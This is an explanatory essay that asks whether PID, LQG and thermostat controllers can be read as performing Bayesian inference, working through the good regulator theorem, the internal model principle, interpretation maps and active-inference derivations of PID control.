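The gain L depends on the dynamics and the cost, and the filter's gain depends on the dynamics and the noise. An engineer can therefore calculate each gain without the other. This is called the separation principle. *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (2021) confirms that the solution comes from two separate Riccati equations. In the rod example, the filter's Riccati equation is P² − qP − qr = 0.

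Separation works because the expected squared error equals the square of the expected error plus the error's variance. With linear dynamics and known outputs, no choice of output changes the variance, so the decision depends only on the mean. The rod operator's expected squared error, (output + m)² + P, is the simplest example. If errors are penalised differently, the split can fail. For example, if a rod that was too long did far more damage than one that was too short, the operator would aim a little short, by an amount that depended on the variance.

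A charge for effort shows the two parts at work. Suppose that shifting the blade away from its neutral position costs as much as an equal length error, so that the operator minimizes the sum of the squared length error and the squared output. The best output is then −m/2. The filter's gain remains 0.5, since the drift and the noise are the same, and the combined rule becomes

new output = 0.75 × old output − 0.25 × sensed error

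This controller discards a quarter of its output at every step. It leaves half of any constant disturbance uncorrected, because the effort of correcting the rest would outweigh the reduction in error. A Bayesian still needs only the controller's stored number, but the posterior mean is now the output times −2. An observer who assumed effort carried no penalty would read every estimate as half its true size.

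When the sensors show the whole state exactly, there is nothing to estimate, and the optimal LQG controller reduces to proportional feedback. The proportional controller described earlier, with k = 1 and c = 4, is optimal if its perception is exact, the disturbance consists of momentary jolts that average out, and squared output is weighted one sixteenth as heavily as squared error. A steady disturbance of 2 left that controller with a permanent error of 0.5. A Bayesian who made these assumptions would make the same error, because they rule out steady disturbances.

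More elaborate LQG controllers are open to the same failure. Besides linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, Baltieri and Buckley list two further assumptions, that the controller knows the noise covariances and that it knows every input to the process. The second is very demanding, because the inputs include outside forces as well as the controller's own actions. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) reports a simulation in which an LQG controller had to bring a one-kilogram block on a frictionless surface to rest at a target position, using noisy measurements of position and velocity. In five runs from random starting points, the controller succeeded. When Baltieri and Buckley added an external force that the controller's model left out, the block approached the target and then moved away, and the controller's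 estimates of position and velocity became inaccurate.

They attribute the failure to the lack of a mechanism such as integral action. The LQG controller had a working Kalman filter, but an integral term with no probabilities would have dealt with a constant force better. The fault is in the model rather than in Bayesian inference, since an LQG controller that treated the external force as another drifting unknown would acquire integral action, as the rod operator does. Still, the failure shows that including a Bayesian component doesn't necessarily bring a controller's behaviour closer to that of a well-informed Bayesian.

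Even a standard LQG controller may not perform explicit inference in the mechanical sense. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) writes the optimal controller for a known system as a single formula that maps sensor readings to outputs and combines the dynamics, the filter's gain and the regulator's gain. The engineer needs the noise variances to calculate the filter's gain, but once that gain has settled, the installed controller needs only its value. A Kalman filter that recalculates its variance at every step would count as explicit inference, because it has separate quantities for the prior and the noise. A filter with a constant gain still tracks the posterior mean but doesn't keep the variances used to calculate the gain.

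### Trading places with a Bayesian

In 2009, a commenter argued that even an explicit Bayesian could not outdo certain linear controllers, which came closest to meeting Kennaway's demand. The commenter was apparently the Steve_Rayhawk whom Kennaway mentioned in his second post, *without models*. He added that a Bayesian who took over from such a controller would need only the controller's internal state and the current perception and reference. Conversely, anyone could set the controller's state from the Bayesian's posterior. The commenter concluded that the controller, together with the system it controls, already does all the information processing that could affect the output.

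In the rod example, for example, an operator who arrives at the 500th rod and finds the output at −2 can adopt a belief with mean 2 and carry on. A log of the previous 499 readings would not improve any later decision. To state the full belief, the operator also needs a variance, and has to calculate it from q and r, which are not in the controller. The operator can get a belief from the output because the operator and the controller are solving the same problem.

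In the same thread, Kennaway had pointed out that a cruise control doesn't notice when passengers get in or out and change how the car responds. The commenter replied that constant coefficients were among the stated conditions. A Bayesian who is certain of those coefficients wouldn't notice either, because it gives a change zero prior probability. A Bayesian who allowed for a change would no longer make optimal decisions for the original problem. Part of the apparent difference between rigid controllers and adaptable Bayesians is therefore a difference between narrow and broad priors.

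None of this settles the argument about mechanism. The 2021 analysis of LQG control notes that only one mapping from readings to outputs is optimal, but that an engineer can rescale or mix the controller's internal states without affecting performance. Kennaway's denial that simple controllers have implicit models can still be true of their parts, though it is harder to maintain that Bayesian mathematics doesn't help explain why those parts succeed.

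### The case for PID control

The commenter, who admitted to never having studied control theory, also proposed conditions under which a full PID controller would be Bayes-optimal. The process must be a controllable second-order linear system with constant coefficients, such as a mass pushed by a force. The only disturbance must be white noise, perception must be noiseless, and the controller must minimize the integral of the squared error. The process must also have been running forever, so that starting effects have died away. Under the prior, the reference must follow a Brownian motion (a random walk in continuous time) plus the integral of a Brownian motion. The commenter thought these conditions were sufficient but not necessary, and cited an example in Robert Stengel's textbook *Optimal Control and Estimation* that treats PID controllers as optimal regulators in LQG problems.

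Taken literally, the list is incomplete. If perception is exact and effort carries no penalty, larger gains always reduce the error, so no finite set of gains is optimal. The commenter noted elsewhere that a simpler controller's ideal gain would likewise be infinite without measurement errors, delays or penalties on control effort. Penalizing effort fixes this but creates another problem, because the D term responds to the error's rate of change, which fluctuates without bound when the reference moves as Brownian motion. As the commenter noted, the controller would then need added filters to keep its output from having infinite power.

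*LQR based improved discrete PID controller design* (2013) takes the error, its rate of change and its integral as the three state variables of a second-order process. The optimal linear-quadratic gains for these variables are then the three gains of a PID controller, so PID control can be exactly optimal for a quadratic cost. This doesn't confirm the Bayesian part of the claim, because the integral is included as a quantity to keep small, not as evidence about anything hidden.

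A different derivation does treat the running sum as evidence. *Reinterpreting PID Controller From the Perspective of State Feedback* (2024) starts from a two-part controller. One part stabilizes the process, and the other, an observer, estimates the combined effect of all disturbances so the controller can cancel it. Substituting one part into the other gives a PI controller (PID without the D term) for a first-order process and a PID controller for a second-order one.

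The substitution is short in the first-order case. Take the earlier process dp/dt = output + d, with the reference at zero, and let f be the estimate of d. The controller's output is −4p − f. The observer compares f with the push it can deduce from the movement of p, and adjusts f at the rate

df/dt = (dp/dt − output) − f

Replacing the output with −4p − f turns the right-hand side into dp/dt + 4p. Adding this up over time gives f = p + 4 × (running sum of p), if both start at zero. The output is therefore

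output = −5 × p − 4 × (running sum of p)

This is a PI controller, and the estimate of the disturbance is now split between the proportional and integral terms. The integral term alone equals the negative of the estimate only when p is zero.

This derivation requires no probabilities, but the Kalman-Bucy filter gives the same observer if d drifts as a random walk, p also receives momentary jolts, and the drift and the jolts have equal variance per unit of time. The factor of 4 is optimal for minimising the squared error plus one sixteenth of the squared net push (output + d). Under these conditions the PI controller is exactly Bayes-optimal, although none of its blocks infers the unknown disturbance.

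### One controller, many problems

The same PI controller, with gains of 5 and 4, is also optimal for a problem with no hidden disturbance at all. Suppose that dp/dt = output, that the controller senses p exactly, and that the cost is

17 × (error)² + 16 × (running sum of errors)² + (output)²

The linear-quadratic regulator for this problem has exactly the gains 5 and 4. Its running sum affects the output because the designer penalises accumulated error, as a supplier might if a shortfall in one hour had to be made up in the next. The sum gives a Bayesian no useful information about the outside world, because the Bayesian already knows everything relevant. In the previous problem, the same sum, with the same gain, was evidence about a drifting disturbance.

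The commenter had stated in 2009 the general point that a linear controller's implicit assumptions about disturbances depend on the reference and the cost, and that one can likewise work out its implicit cost only with a model of the disturbances and the reference. A controller that is optimal for several problems can also do well on problems close to any of them, as the gauge with r = 6 illustrates.

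A similar difficulty arises if the reference, the rods' desired length, also drifts and the gauge shows only the noisy difference between the actual and desired lengths. If the disturbance's steps have variance 0.4 and the reference's independent steps have variance 0.6, the difference drifts with variance 1, and a gain of 0.5 is still optimal. But the stored output now estimates the gap between the disturbance and the reference, and gives little information about either one separately. The commenter had noticed this about the PID controller, whose state reflects a Bayesian's knowledge of future differences between the reference and the effects of disturbances, but not all of the Bayesian's knowledge of each.

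Another reader asked whether there was a name for a summary that is sufficient only for choosing what to do. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information in the data about some unknown quantity. Someone replied that every sufficient statistic is sufficient only for some set of questions. The rod machine's stored output is enough to choose the next blade position, but a maintenance engineer couldn't use it to work out how far the tool has worn.

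## Formal tests for reading a system's states as beliefs

An operator who takes over the rod machine can turn its stored output into a belief about the disturbance and continue the task from there. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, gave a general mathematical test for whether a device allows this. Recent work has connected the test to two older theorems from cybernetics and control theory. Both theorems prove less than the claim people cite them for, that successful controllers must contain models.

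### Interpretation maps and the consistency condition

The test needs a description of the device and a proposed reading of it. Virgo and colleagues call the description a machine. It consists of a set of internal states, a set of possible inputs and a rule for how each input changes the state. The rule may involve chance.

The proposed reading has two parts, an interpretation map and an assumed model of the world. The map assigns each of the device's states a probability distribution over a hidden variable, and the observer treats that distribution as the device's belief. The model gives the probability of each input for each value of the hidden variable and specifies how the hidden variable changes from one step to the next.

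For any state and input, an observer can find the new belief in two ways. They can use Bayes' rule and the assumed model to update the belief assigned to the old state, or they can let the device change state and look up the belief assigned to the new state. The reading is consistent if both ways always give the same distribution.

The definition's one exception is that it allows any new belief after an input to which the old belief gave zero probability. Bayes' rule divides by that probability, so it is undefined in this case.

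Virgo and colleagues deliberately left the device's real surroundings out of the condition, because a reasoner's beliefs can be coherent but false. This can happen, for instance, when someone moves the reasoner to an environment where its inferences no longer hold.

### A counter that weighs two coins

One of the paper's examples is a counter that adds 1 for heads and subtracts 1 for tails. Its state n is the number of heads minus the number of tails. On the proposed reading, somebody is repeatedly tossing one of two coins, which land heads with probability 0.75 and 0.25. Each head multiplies the odds on the first coin by 3 and each tail divides them by 3. If the odds are even at n = 0, then

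odds on the 0.75 coin = 3^n

At n = 2 the odds are 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. Suppose that the next toss is a head. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are 0.9 × 0.75 to 0.1 × 0.25, or 27 to 1. The counter meanwhile moves to 3, and 3^3 is 27. After a tail, Bayes' rule gives 3 to 1 and the counter moves to 1, which again agrees. The same arithmetic works at every n, so the reading is consistent. (The formula for these beliefs in the paper's appendix has a misprint that makes the two probabilities add up to one half. The figures here follow from the stated biases.)

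The counter's states match the Bayesian posterior exactly after every possible sequence of tosses, but the counter does not perform explicit inference. It contains no probabilities. Unlike the model neuron described earlier, which also adds up evidence, it has no separate quantities for the prior and the likelihoods. The 3 that turns a count into odds belongs to the interpretation map, not to the counter.

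A reading can also fail. If the two coins had biases of 0.75 and 0.5, a head would multiply the odds by 1.5 and a tail would halve them, so a head followed by a tail should leave the odds at three quarters of their old value. But the counter would be back in its old state, and the same state can't represent two different beliefs. Unless it is already certain which coin it is, the reading works for two different coins only if their biases add up to 1, like 0.75 and 0.25.

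### How much the test leaves open

Coins with biases of 0.9 and 0.1, which are also mirror images, give odds of 9^n, so n = 2 means 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Changing the prior odds at n = 0 produces more readings. Virgo and colleagues accept that nobody can choose between such readings by studying the device's internal dynamics, though they leave open that the designer's intention or the history of natural selection might settle the choice. The rod machine has the same ambiguity, since its stored output is consistent with both a confident and an unconfident Bayesian reasoner.

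One can even read the same device as holding beliefs about different questions. Another of the paper's machines keeps separate tallies of heads and tails. If both tallies start at 1, one can read them as a belief about a single coin whose bias could be anything between 0 and 1. After three heads and one tail, the tallies are 4 and 2, and the probability of heads on the next toss is about 0.67. But the difference between the tallies is 2, so the two-coin reading also applies, and it gives a probability of 0.9 for the 0.75 coin and 0.7 for heads on the next toss.

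A consistent reading can also be badly wrong about the world. If the coin is fair, the counter will typically be about 10 away from zero after 100 tosses. The two-coin reading then assigns odds of about 59,000 to 1 in favour of one of its two coins, although neither is being tossed.

Every machine has at least one trivial consistent reading, in which the inputs carry no information and every state corresponds to the same belief. For example, a stone can be read as holding a probability of 0.3 that it will rain tomorrow, whatever happens to it. The existence of a consistent reading is therefore no evidence of inference.

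Many machines have only trivial readings. For machines with discrete states, the condition depends on which changes of state are possible, not on how probable they are. If every input can take the device from any state to any other, all the states must carry the same belief, because any of them could follow the same state and input. A counter with a fault that makes it jump to an arbitrary number once in a million tosses therefore has only trivial readings, although it would nearly always agree with a perfect counter over a few hundred tosses. An exact test is too strict for such devices. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate inference, but did not supply any.

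### The thermostat's relay

The paper's definition applies to the relay that switches the heating in a thermostat, although the paper doesn't discuss thermostats. The relay has two states, on and off, and three inputs. A reading below 20 turns it on, a reading above 21 turns it off, and a reading in between changes nothing.

If the hidden variable is which threshold the temperature crossed last, "on" stands for certainty that it was the lower one and "off" for certainty that it was the upper one. This interpretation is consistent. Its only beliefs are 0 and 1, because each temperature reading outside the band shows which threshold was crossed last. A Bayesian who had seen only readings inside the band might be unsure, but the relay has no third state to represent doubt.

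A more ambitious interpretation, in which the relay's state represents a probability, fails because the relay can't accumulate evidence. Suppose a window stays either open or shut, and cold readings are more common when it is open. "On" might then stand for a probability of 0.8 that the window is open. One cold reading turns the relay on. A second should raise the probability further, but the relay is already on, so its state doesn't change.

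Graded beliefs can pass the test if the observer assumes an odd enough world. Suppose the window has no effect on the temperature. After each reading below 20, somebody resets the window and leaves it open with probability 0.9. After each reading above 21, they reset it and leave it open with probability 0.1. Otherwise nobody touches it. "On" can then consistently stand for a 0.9 probability that the window is open, and "off" for 0.1, because a second cold reading only leads to another reset with the same probability. So whether a relay can hold beliefs other than 0 and 1 depends on the hidden variable.

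These readings don't depend on how well the thermostat works. Swapping its contacts doesn't change how the relay responds to the sensor, so every consistent reading remains consistent after the swap, just as the mutual information stayed the same. The 2021 definition covers only a device's inputs, and Virgo and colleagues left deliberate action to later work.

### Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem

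Defenders of implicit models have long been able to cite the theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). The paper concluded that regulation requires modelling, and that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the paper has more than 1,700 citations, and people still disagree about whether it proves what its title claims.

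The theorem concerns events in a system, actions by a regulator, and outcomes that the two jointly determine. Regulation succeeds when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. In the earlier example of the lamp with a toggle button, the event is whether the lamp starts on or off, the action is to press or not, and the outcome is the lamp's final state. Pressing only when the lamp is on is an optimal policy.

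For the proof, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event with different actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability between two such actions, in one direction or the other, makes their outcomes' probabilities more unequal and so lowers the entropy, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal. All the actions it uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so the regulator can keep one and drop the rest. This leaves a function from system events to actions, which is why Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system.

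The theorem holds only for the simplest optimal regulators, although the paper's title refers to every good regulator. If the lamp had two identical buttons, someone who chose between them at random would do just as well, but their actions would not be a function of the lamp's state. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this and describe such regulators as unnecessarily complex.

A bigger problem is how broadly the theorem uses the word "model". If a button that always turns the lamp off replaces the toggle, the simplest optimal policy is to press it every time, and the function maps both "on" and "off" to "press". A brick resting on the button would then be a model of the lamp, although nobody could learn about the lamp by examining the brick. John Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the original paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had seen in mathematics,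 given what people usually do when they make a model.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows chance to affect the outcome as well, which widens the theorem's scope but does not strengthen its notion of a model. The result still holds because a random mixture of policies never has lower entropy than the best policy in the mixture, so an optimal regulator never needs to randomize. This is a fact about minimizing entropy, and it would be true even of a regulator that looked up its actions in a table.

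The thermostat falls outside the theorem anyway. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to errors from regulators that respond to the causes of errors. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain generates heat only after the blood has cooled. But when icy air passes over the cow, nerves in the skin detect the cold, and the brain temperature rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby call error control "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method" because it always leaves some variation. They say the theorem applies to it too, but the theorem still requires minimal entropy. A thermostat that lets the room vary between 20 and 21 degrees does not achieve this, because the same heater could hold a narrower band by switching more often.

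The relay's state is also not a function of the current temperature, since the relay may be on or off at 20.5 degrees. It becomes a function only if one includes past temperatures among the system's events, which Conant and Ashby permit. The relay's state then depends on which threshold the temperature crossed last, the same fact identified by the simplest consistent reading of the relay.

### The internal model principle

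A related result in control theory, the internal model principle, holds that, under suitable assumptions, a controller that can counteract a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever generates them. Integral control, which acts on a running sum of the error, gives this idea some support. Once the error is zero, the sum stays constant, as a constant disturbance does. If the disturbance grows at a steady rate, the output must keep changing to cancel it, but a single running sum changes only while some error remains. Adding a running sum of that sum can remove the error, because the controller can then produce a steadily growing output even when the error is zero.

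Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, investigated whether the principle's notion of a model is related to that of a Bayesian model. By their definition, one system models another if a map from the other's states onto its own respects the dynamics of both. For systems without inputs, this means that advancing the original system one step and then mapping its state gives the same result as mapping its state first and then advancing the model one step. For example, a 12-hour clock models the 24-hour day. The map sends both 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. to 3. An hour later, the time is 4 a.m. or 4 p.m., both of which map to 4, and the clock has also moved from 3 to 4.

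The principle needs four assumptions in their formulation:

- The whole consists of an environment that generates disturbances, a plant (the thing under control) and a controller. Nothing influences the environment.
- From any starting point, the plant and environment eventually reach the target states and stay there.
- Once they are there, the controller runs without responding to the plant.
- Each state of the environment that can then occur goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

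Under the first three assumptions, the controller models the whole system, including itself. The classic conclusion that it models the environment requires the fourth assumption, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to motivate in practice. They also describe the third as strong. A controller that uses error feedback in the presence of noise, with some margin around its reference, must keep reacting to stay within that margin.

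An idealized rod machine with a perfect gauge, a gain of 1 and a constant disturbance satisfies all four assumptions. From the second rod onwards, the error is zero and the stored output stays at the negative of the disturbance. The stored output is then a model of the disturbance, although the model only stays constant. If the gauge is noisy, the machine has to respond to every reading, which violates the third assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the noisy machine, which is the version with something to infer. A thermostat also violates the third assumption, because it keeps switching while the room is on target. On a day of constant cold it violates the fourth as well, because the room's temperature cycles while the environment stays the same.

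Baltieri and colleagues then prove that whenever one system models another in this way, and neither has inputs, the first can be consistently read as doing Bayesian filtering, which is Bayesian inference about a changing quantity. The beliefs are sets of possibilities, without numerical probabilities. When the clock shows 3, the belief is "3 a.m. or 3 p.m.", and an hour later it is "4 a.m. or 4 p.m.".

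The posterior ignores the observation but still satisfies a form of Bayes' rule under the assumed model of the world. The model blurs the real day so that either 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. may follow 3 p.m., so even somebody who learned that it was exactly 3 p.m. would know no more about the next hour than the clock shows. Baltieri and colleagues call this a simplistic case of Bayesian filtering, and they regard interpretation maps as the more general notion of a model. The result links control theory to Bayesian inference, but in a case where evidence makes no difference.

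### Regulators whose beliefs are sets

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, the same four researchers (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) include actions in the definition, which makes it more useful for ordinary controllers. They consider an agent whose state determines its action, and an environment that reacts to the action and returns a sensor reading. An observer chooses a "good set" of joint states of agent and environment. The agent is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset, called a regulating set, that the system never leaves once inside it.

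For each state of the agent, the belief is the set of environment states that can accompany it in the regulating set. The theorem shows that these beliefs always update consistently, provided that the agent may also forget, or adopt a larger set of possibilities than the evidence requires. The beliefs also always imply that the goal is currently being met.

The thermostat now qualifies. Suppose the room warms by half a degree each minute with the heating on and cools by half a degree each minute with it off, and the observer wants it to stay between 19 and 22 degrees. In half-degree steps, the temperature rises from 19.5 to 21 while the relay is on and falls from 21.5 to 20 while it is off. These pairs of temperature and relay state form a regulating set, so "on" means "between 19.5 and 21" and "off" means "between 20 and 21.5".

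The relay has to lose information here. If it is on, a minute of heating will bring the room to between 20 and 21.5. A reading above 21 then leaves 21.5 as the only possibility. But that reading switches the relay off, and "off" stands for any temperature from 20 to 21.5. The relay has no state that records the more precise conclusion.

The observer could also have chosen a larger regulating set, in which "on" means 19 to 21.5 and "off" means 19.5 to 22. The relay and the goal would be the same, but the beliefs would be vaguer. Virgo and colleagues hold that beliefs and goals belong to the observer as much as to the agent, in the spirit of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, but that the patterns that make a reading possible are real features of the system's dynamics. One such feature is that the thermostat regulates the temperature. If its contacts are swapped, the temperature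 keeps rising or keeps falling, and no regulating set exists within the observer's limits, so this theorem, unlike the 2021 test, distinguishes the two devices.

The theorem covers every good regulator, so some of the models it yields are trivial. A doorstop that holds a door where somebody wants it has only one state, so under the theorem it has a belief about the door and its surroundings that never changes. Virgo and colleagues see no reason to take this reading seriously, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always begin by building a model. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, whose state changes with each clue in a way that rules out suspects. The relay is nearer to the doorstop, since its two beliefs differ only at the ends of the range. Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a measure of where a system lies between the doorstop and the detective.

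Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, responds to empty models by tightening the definition of a model. He argues that the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle both count systems that use no internal model as having one, and so provide no evidence that agents need one. In his view, a model must also make predictions that represent variables in the target system, in a form that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. The Smith predictor meets this requirement because it runs a copy of the process and acts on the result. The coin counter fails it because, although someone who knows the interpretation map can look at n = 2 and predict heads with probability 0.7, the counter does not use the prediction. This view is close to Kennaway's and compatible with the mathematics of interpretation maps, which concerns what an observer can consistently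 say about a device's states.

The 2025 theorem is also limited to deterministic systems in discrete time, which matters for noisy controllers. According to the paper, how to extend it to probabilistic systems is not obvious. Its beliefs only separate what is possible from what is not, without degrees of probability. For the rod machine, the Bayesian description was informative because it picked out a gain of 0.5 for one ratio of drift to noise and a gain of one third for another. With Gaussian noise, every disturbance is possible after every reading, so possibility alone gives no basis for distinguishing those two gains.

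## What it takes to approximate Bayesian inference

Saying that a system approximates Bayesian inference may mean that its outputs are close to those Bayes' rule would give, that its steps simplify the Bayesian calculation, or that its rule follows from Bayes' rule given enough added assumptions. One of these claims can be true of a system when another is false.

The printed table of thermometer readings gives exactly the Bayesian outputs, and anyone who knows the prior and the noise can derive its entries from Bayes' rule. But looking up an entry involves none of the steps of a Bayesian calculation.

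In the opposite case, an operator of the rod machine carries out the whole Kalman calculation but believes that the gauge's noise variance is 20 when it is really 2. The operator settles on a gain of 0.2 and has a mean squared error of 3, which is 50% above the minimum. A plain integral controller with a gain of 0.5 would do better without using any probabilities. *Control when confidence is costly* (Olivos Castillo, Schrater and Pitkow, 2024) describes a controller deliberately designed to make this kind of mistake. It estimates a hidden position by the usual Bayesian recursion, but with wrong values for the noise and for how unstable the world is. The design penalises precise beliefs, by analogy with the energy a brain uses for nerve impulses, and the controller reduces this penalty by holding vaguer beliefs and moving more to make up for its errors.

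A controller's outputs can also be close to the Bayesian ones when its rule doesn't follow from the assumed model. If the rod machine's gauge is perfect, the Bayesian gain is 1. A gain of 1.1 gives a mean squared error only 1 per cent above the minimum, although no combination of drift and noise variances in that model makes 1.1 the right gain. It is exactly right in a different model, where each random step of the disturbance is followed one rod later by a further push in the same direction, a tenth as large, because the latest error then predicts that push. Whether a rule counts as derivable therefore depends on which assumptions one may add. A rule that follows from false assumptions can also perform badly, as the fixed gain of 0.5 does when the gauge becomes much noisier.

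### Variational inference and free energy

Statisticians often approximate Bayesian inference deliberately. The divisor in Bayes' rule, P(D), is a sum over all the rival hypotheses, and with many unknowns it can be far too long to calculate. Variational inference avoids the sum. It picks a simple family of distributions, such as the Gaussians, and looks for the member that best matches the posterior. The measure of mismatch is the free energy:

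F = average of [ln q(H) − ln P(H, D)]

Here q is the trial belief, the average is over hypotheses weighted by q, and P(H, D) is the prior times the likelihood. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, use the fact that this equals

F = −ln P(D) + divergence of q from the posterior

The quantity −ln P(D) is the surprise, which is large when the data are improbable. The divergence is zero if q equals the posterior and positive otherwise, so F can't be lower than the surprise. Changing q to lower F brings q closer to the posterior, and this doesn't require calculating P(D).

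In the two-urn example, suppose that a marble from urn A is green with probability 0.6 and one from urn B with probability 0.2, and that the prior on A is again 0.4. The products of prior and likelihood are 0.24 for A and 0.12 for B. After a green marble is drawn, keeping the belief in A at 0.4 gives a free energy of 1.17. Raising the belief to 0.5 lowers the free energy to 1.08, and raising it to two thirds, the exact posterior, lowers it to its minimum of 1.02, which equals the surprise. The search reached the exact posterior because the family included it. If the family contained only Gaussians and the posterior had two peaks, some divergence would remain.

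With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, and apart from terms that don't depend on the estimate, free energy becomes a sum of squared errors, each multiplied by a precision, which is the reciprocal of a variance. For the room with a prior mean of 20, a reading of 24 and both variances equal to 4,

F = ½ × [(24 − x)² / 4 + (x − 20)² / 4]

where x is the estimate. A device can minimise this by gradient descent, which means repeatedly moving x down the slope of F. With a step equal to the slope, x goes from 20 to 21, 21.5 and 21.75, and approaches the Bayesian answer of 22. A device that stopped after two steps would be an approximation in the sense of simplified steps and, with an estimate of 21.5, in the sense of close outputs too.

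Besides changing x, a system could lower F by cooling the room, which would bring the reading down towards the estimate and shrink the first term. Active inference, a theory that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work, treats perception and action as two ways of reducing the same free energy. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) explains that the theory combines what an agent knows about its environment and what it wants in a single function. A controller's reference then becomes a prior, so a thermostat set to 20 degrees is described as expecting 20 degrees. This definition removes the difference between a target and an expectation, which separated the controller's rule from the estimator's.

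### PID control as active inference

Baltieri and Buckley used this framework to derive the PID rule. They start from a generative model, which is a set of assumptions about how hidden causes produce sensor readings. For a cruise control, the core of their model is

reading = x + noise

rate of change of x = −α × (x − reference) + noise

where x is the car's speed. According to the second line, the car returns to the set speed by itself, at a rate α. The model has matching lines for the speed's first and second rates of change, each with its own noise, which they assume to be smooth enough for these rates to exist.

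Free energy is then half the sum of the squared errors, weighted by their precisions. Some errors are gaps between the readings and the estimates, and the others are gaps between the estimates and what the model's dynamics imply. The estimates and the output both change by gradient descent on free energy. The output can reduce only the first kind of error, since it affects the estimates only through the readings.

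Two further assumptions lead to PID control. Baltieri and Buckley make α enormous (100,000 in their simulations) and give the readings low precision, which fixes the estimate at the reference whatever the sensor shows. They also assume that one more unit of output raises the reading, its rate of change and its second rate of change by one unit each. With a constant reference, and with error meaning reference minus reading, the rule for the output is

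rate of change of output = a × error + b × (error's rate of change) + c × (error's second rate of change)

where a, b and c are the precisions of the reading and of its first and second rates of change. Adding this up over time gives

output = a × (running sum of errors) + b × error + c × (error's rate of change)

This is a PID controller whose three gains are inverse variances. On this reading, the earlier PI controller's integral gain of 4 corresponds to an assumed noise variance of 0.25 in the sensed value, and its proportional gain of 5 corresponds to an assumed noise variance of 0.2 in that value's rate of change.

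The derivation proves that a factory-built PID controller follows the same rule as a system that reduces free energy under this model. This also holds for badly tuned controllers, because every positive gain is the reciprocal of some variance. An engineer could choose gains that made the car's speed swing up and down, and those gains would correspond to different variances.

The derivation doesn't prove that the controller's outputs are close to those of a well-informed Bayesian. If the car is travelling at 8 km/h and the set speed is 10, the controller's estimate of the speed stays at 10. The Kalman filter in the rod machine uses the gauge readings to update its estimate of the disturbance, but in this derivation the readings change only the output. The estimate is approximately what Bayesian inference would give somebody who was already almost certain that the car was at the set speed.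 Baltieri and Buckley acknowledge that the model is unrealistic, since an action need not change a quantity and its rates of change equally, and they call the resulting control sub-optimal.

They defend such models in a commentary, *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops* (2019). They argue that a generative model can describe the relations between sensing and acting that matter for behaviour without describing the world accurately. "Inference" then means working out the actions that will bring about a desired state. This usage is mathematically consistent, but it makes "the controller performs approximate inference" a much weaker claim than most people would suppose, because the controller need not find anything out.

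The derivation also doesn't show that the gains work as precisions inside the device. Earlier, gains of 5 and 4 were Bayes-optimal for a controller with an exact sensor and a drifting disturbance. Here the same gains describe a noisy sensor, in a model with no variable for the disturbance. Gains set at the factory also stay the same when the sensor's true precision changes.

Baltieri and Buckley used the idea to design a controller whose gains change. Its rule raises a gain while the gain times the squared error is below 1 and lowers it when the product is above 1, so the gain settles near the reciprocal of the average squared error, as a precision should. In a simulation of 20 cars with random initial gains, cars whose gains had adapted built up less error after a sudden disturbance. Their speed also varied more, because the controllers had become more sensitive to noise. The researchers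 had stopped the adaptation before the disturbance. With the estimate fixed at the reference, a faulty speedometer and a real gust of wind both enlarge the same error, so the rule responds to both in the same way. Baltieri and Buckley suggest adding priors about how quickly the noise can change.

In this framework, adjusting the precision of the model's dynamics also slowed the car's response to a new target speed without changing its response to wind. Baltieri (2020), in *A Bayesian perspective on classical control*, presents such design choices as priors within one free-energy function. This is useful to engineers whether or not ordinary PID controllers hold beliefs.

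### The steam engine's governor

Philosophers had already argued about a similar device, James Watt's centrifugal governor, which keeps a steam engine's speed steady. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two metal balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

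In the standard equations for the governor, the square of the resting speed is inversely proportional to the load. A load 10 per cent heavier therefore makes the engine settle about 5 per cent slower. Like the proportional controller, the governor leaves an error, because the arms must hang lower to keep the valve further open.

In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to challenge the view that cognition is computation over internal representations. A computational governor would measure the flywheel's speed and then calculate how to adjust the valve. Watt's governor has no such sequence of steps and uses no symbols. Its arms and the engine continuously influence each other, and van Gelder argued that the mathematics of dynamical systems describes this better than the language of computation does.

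William Bechtel disagreed in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998). He argued that the angle of the governor's arms stands in for the flywheel's speed, and that standing in for something outside the system is one function of a representation. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that people resist this conclusion mainly because the governor's parts act on one another by physical force. That is a weak reason to deny representation, since the parts of a mechanical calculator push one another too. However, Bechtel's claim is only about the present speed, so it doesn't show that the governor represents a prediction or a degree of confidence.

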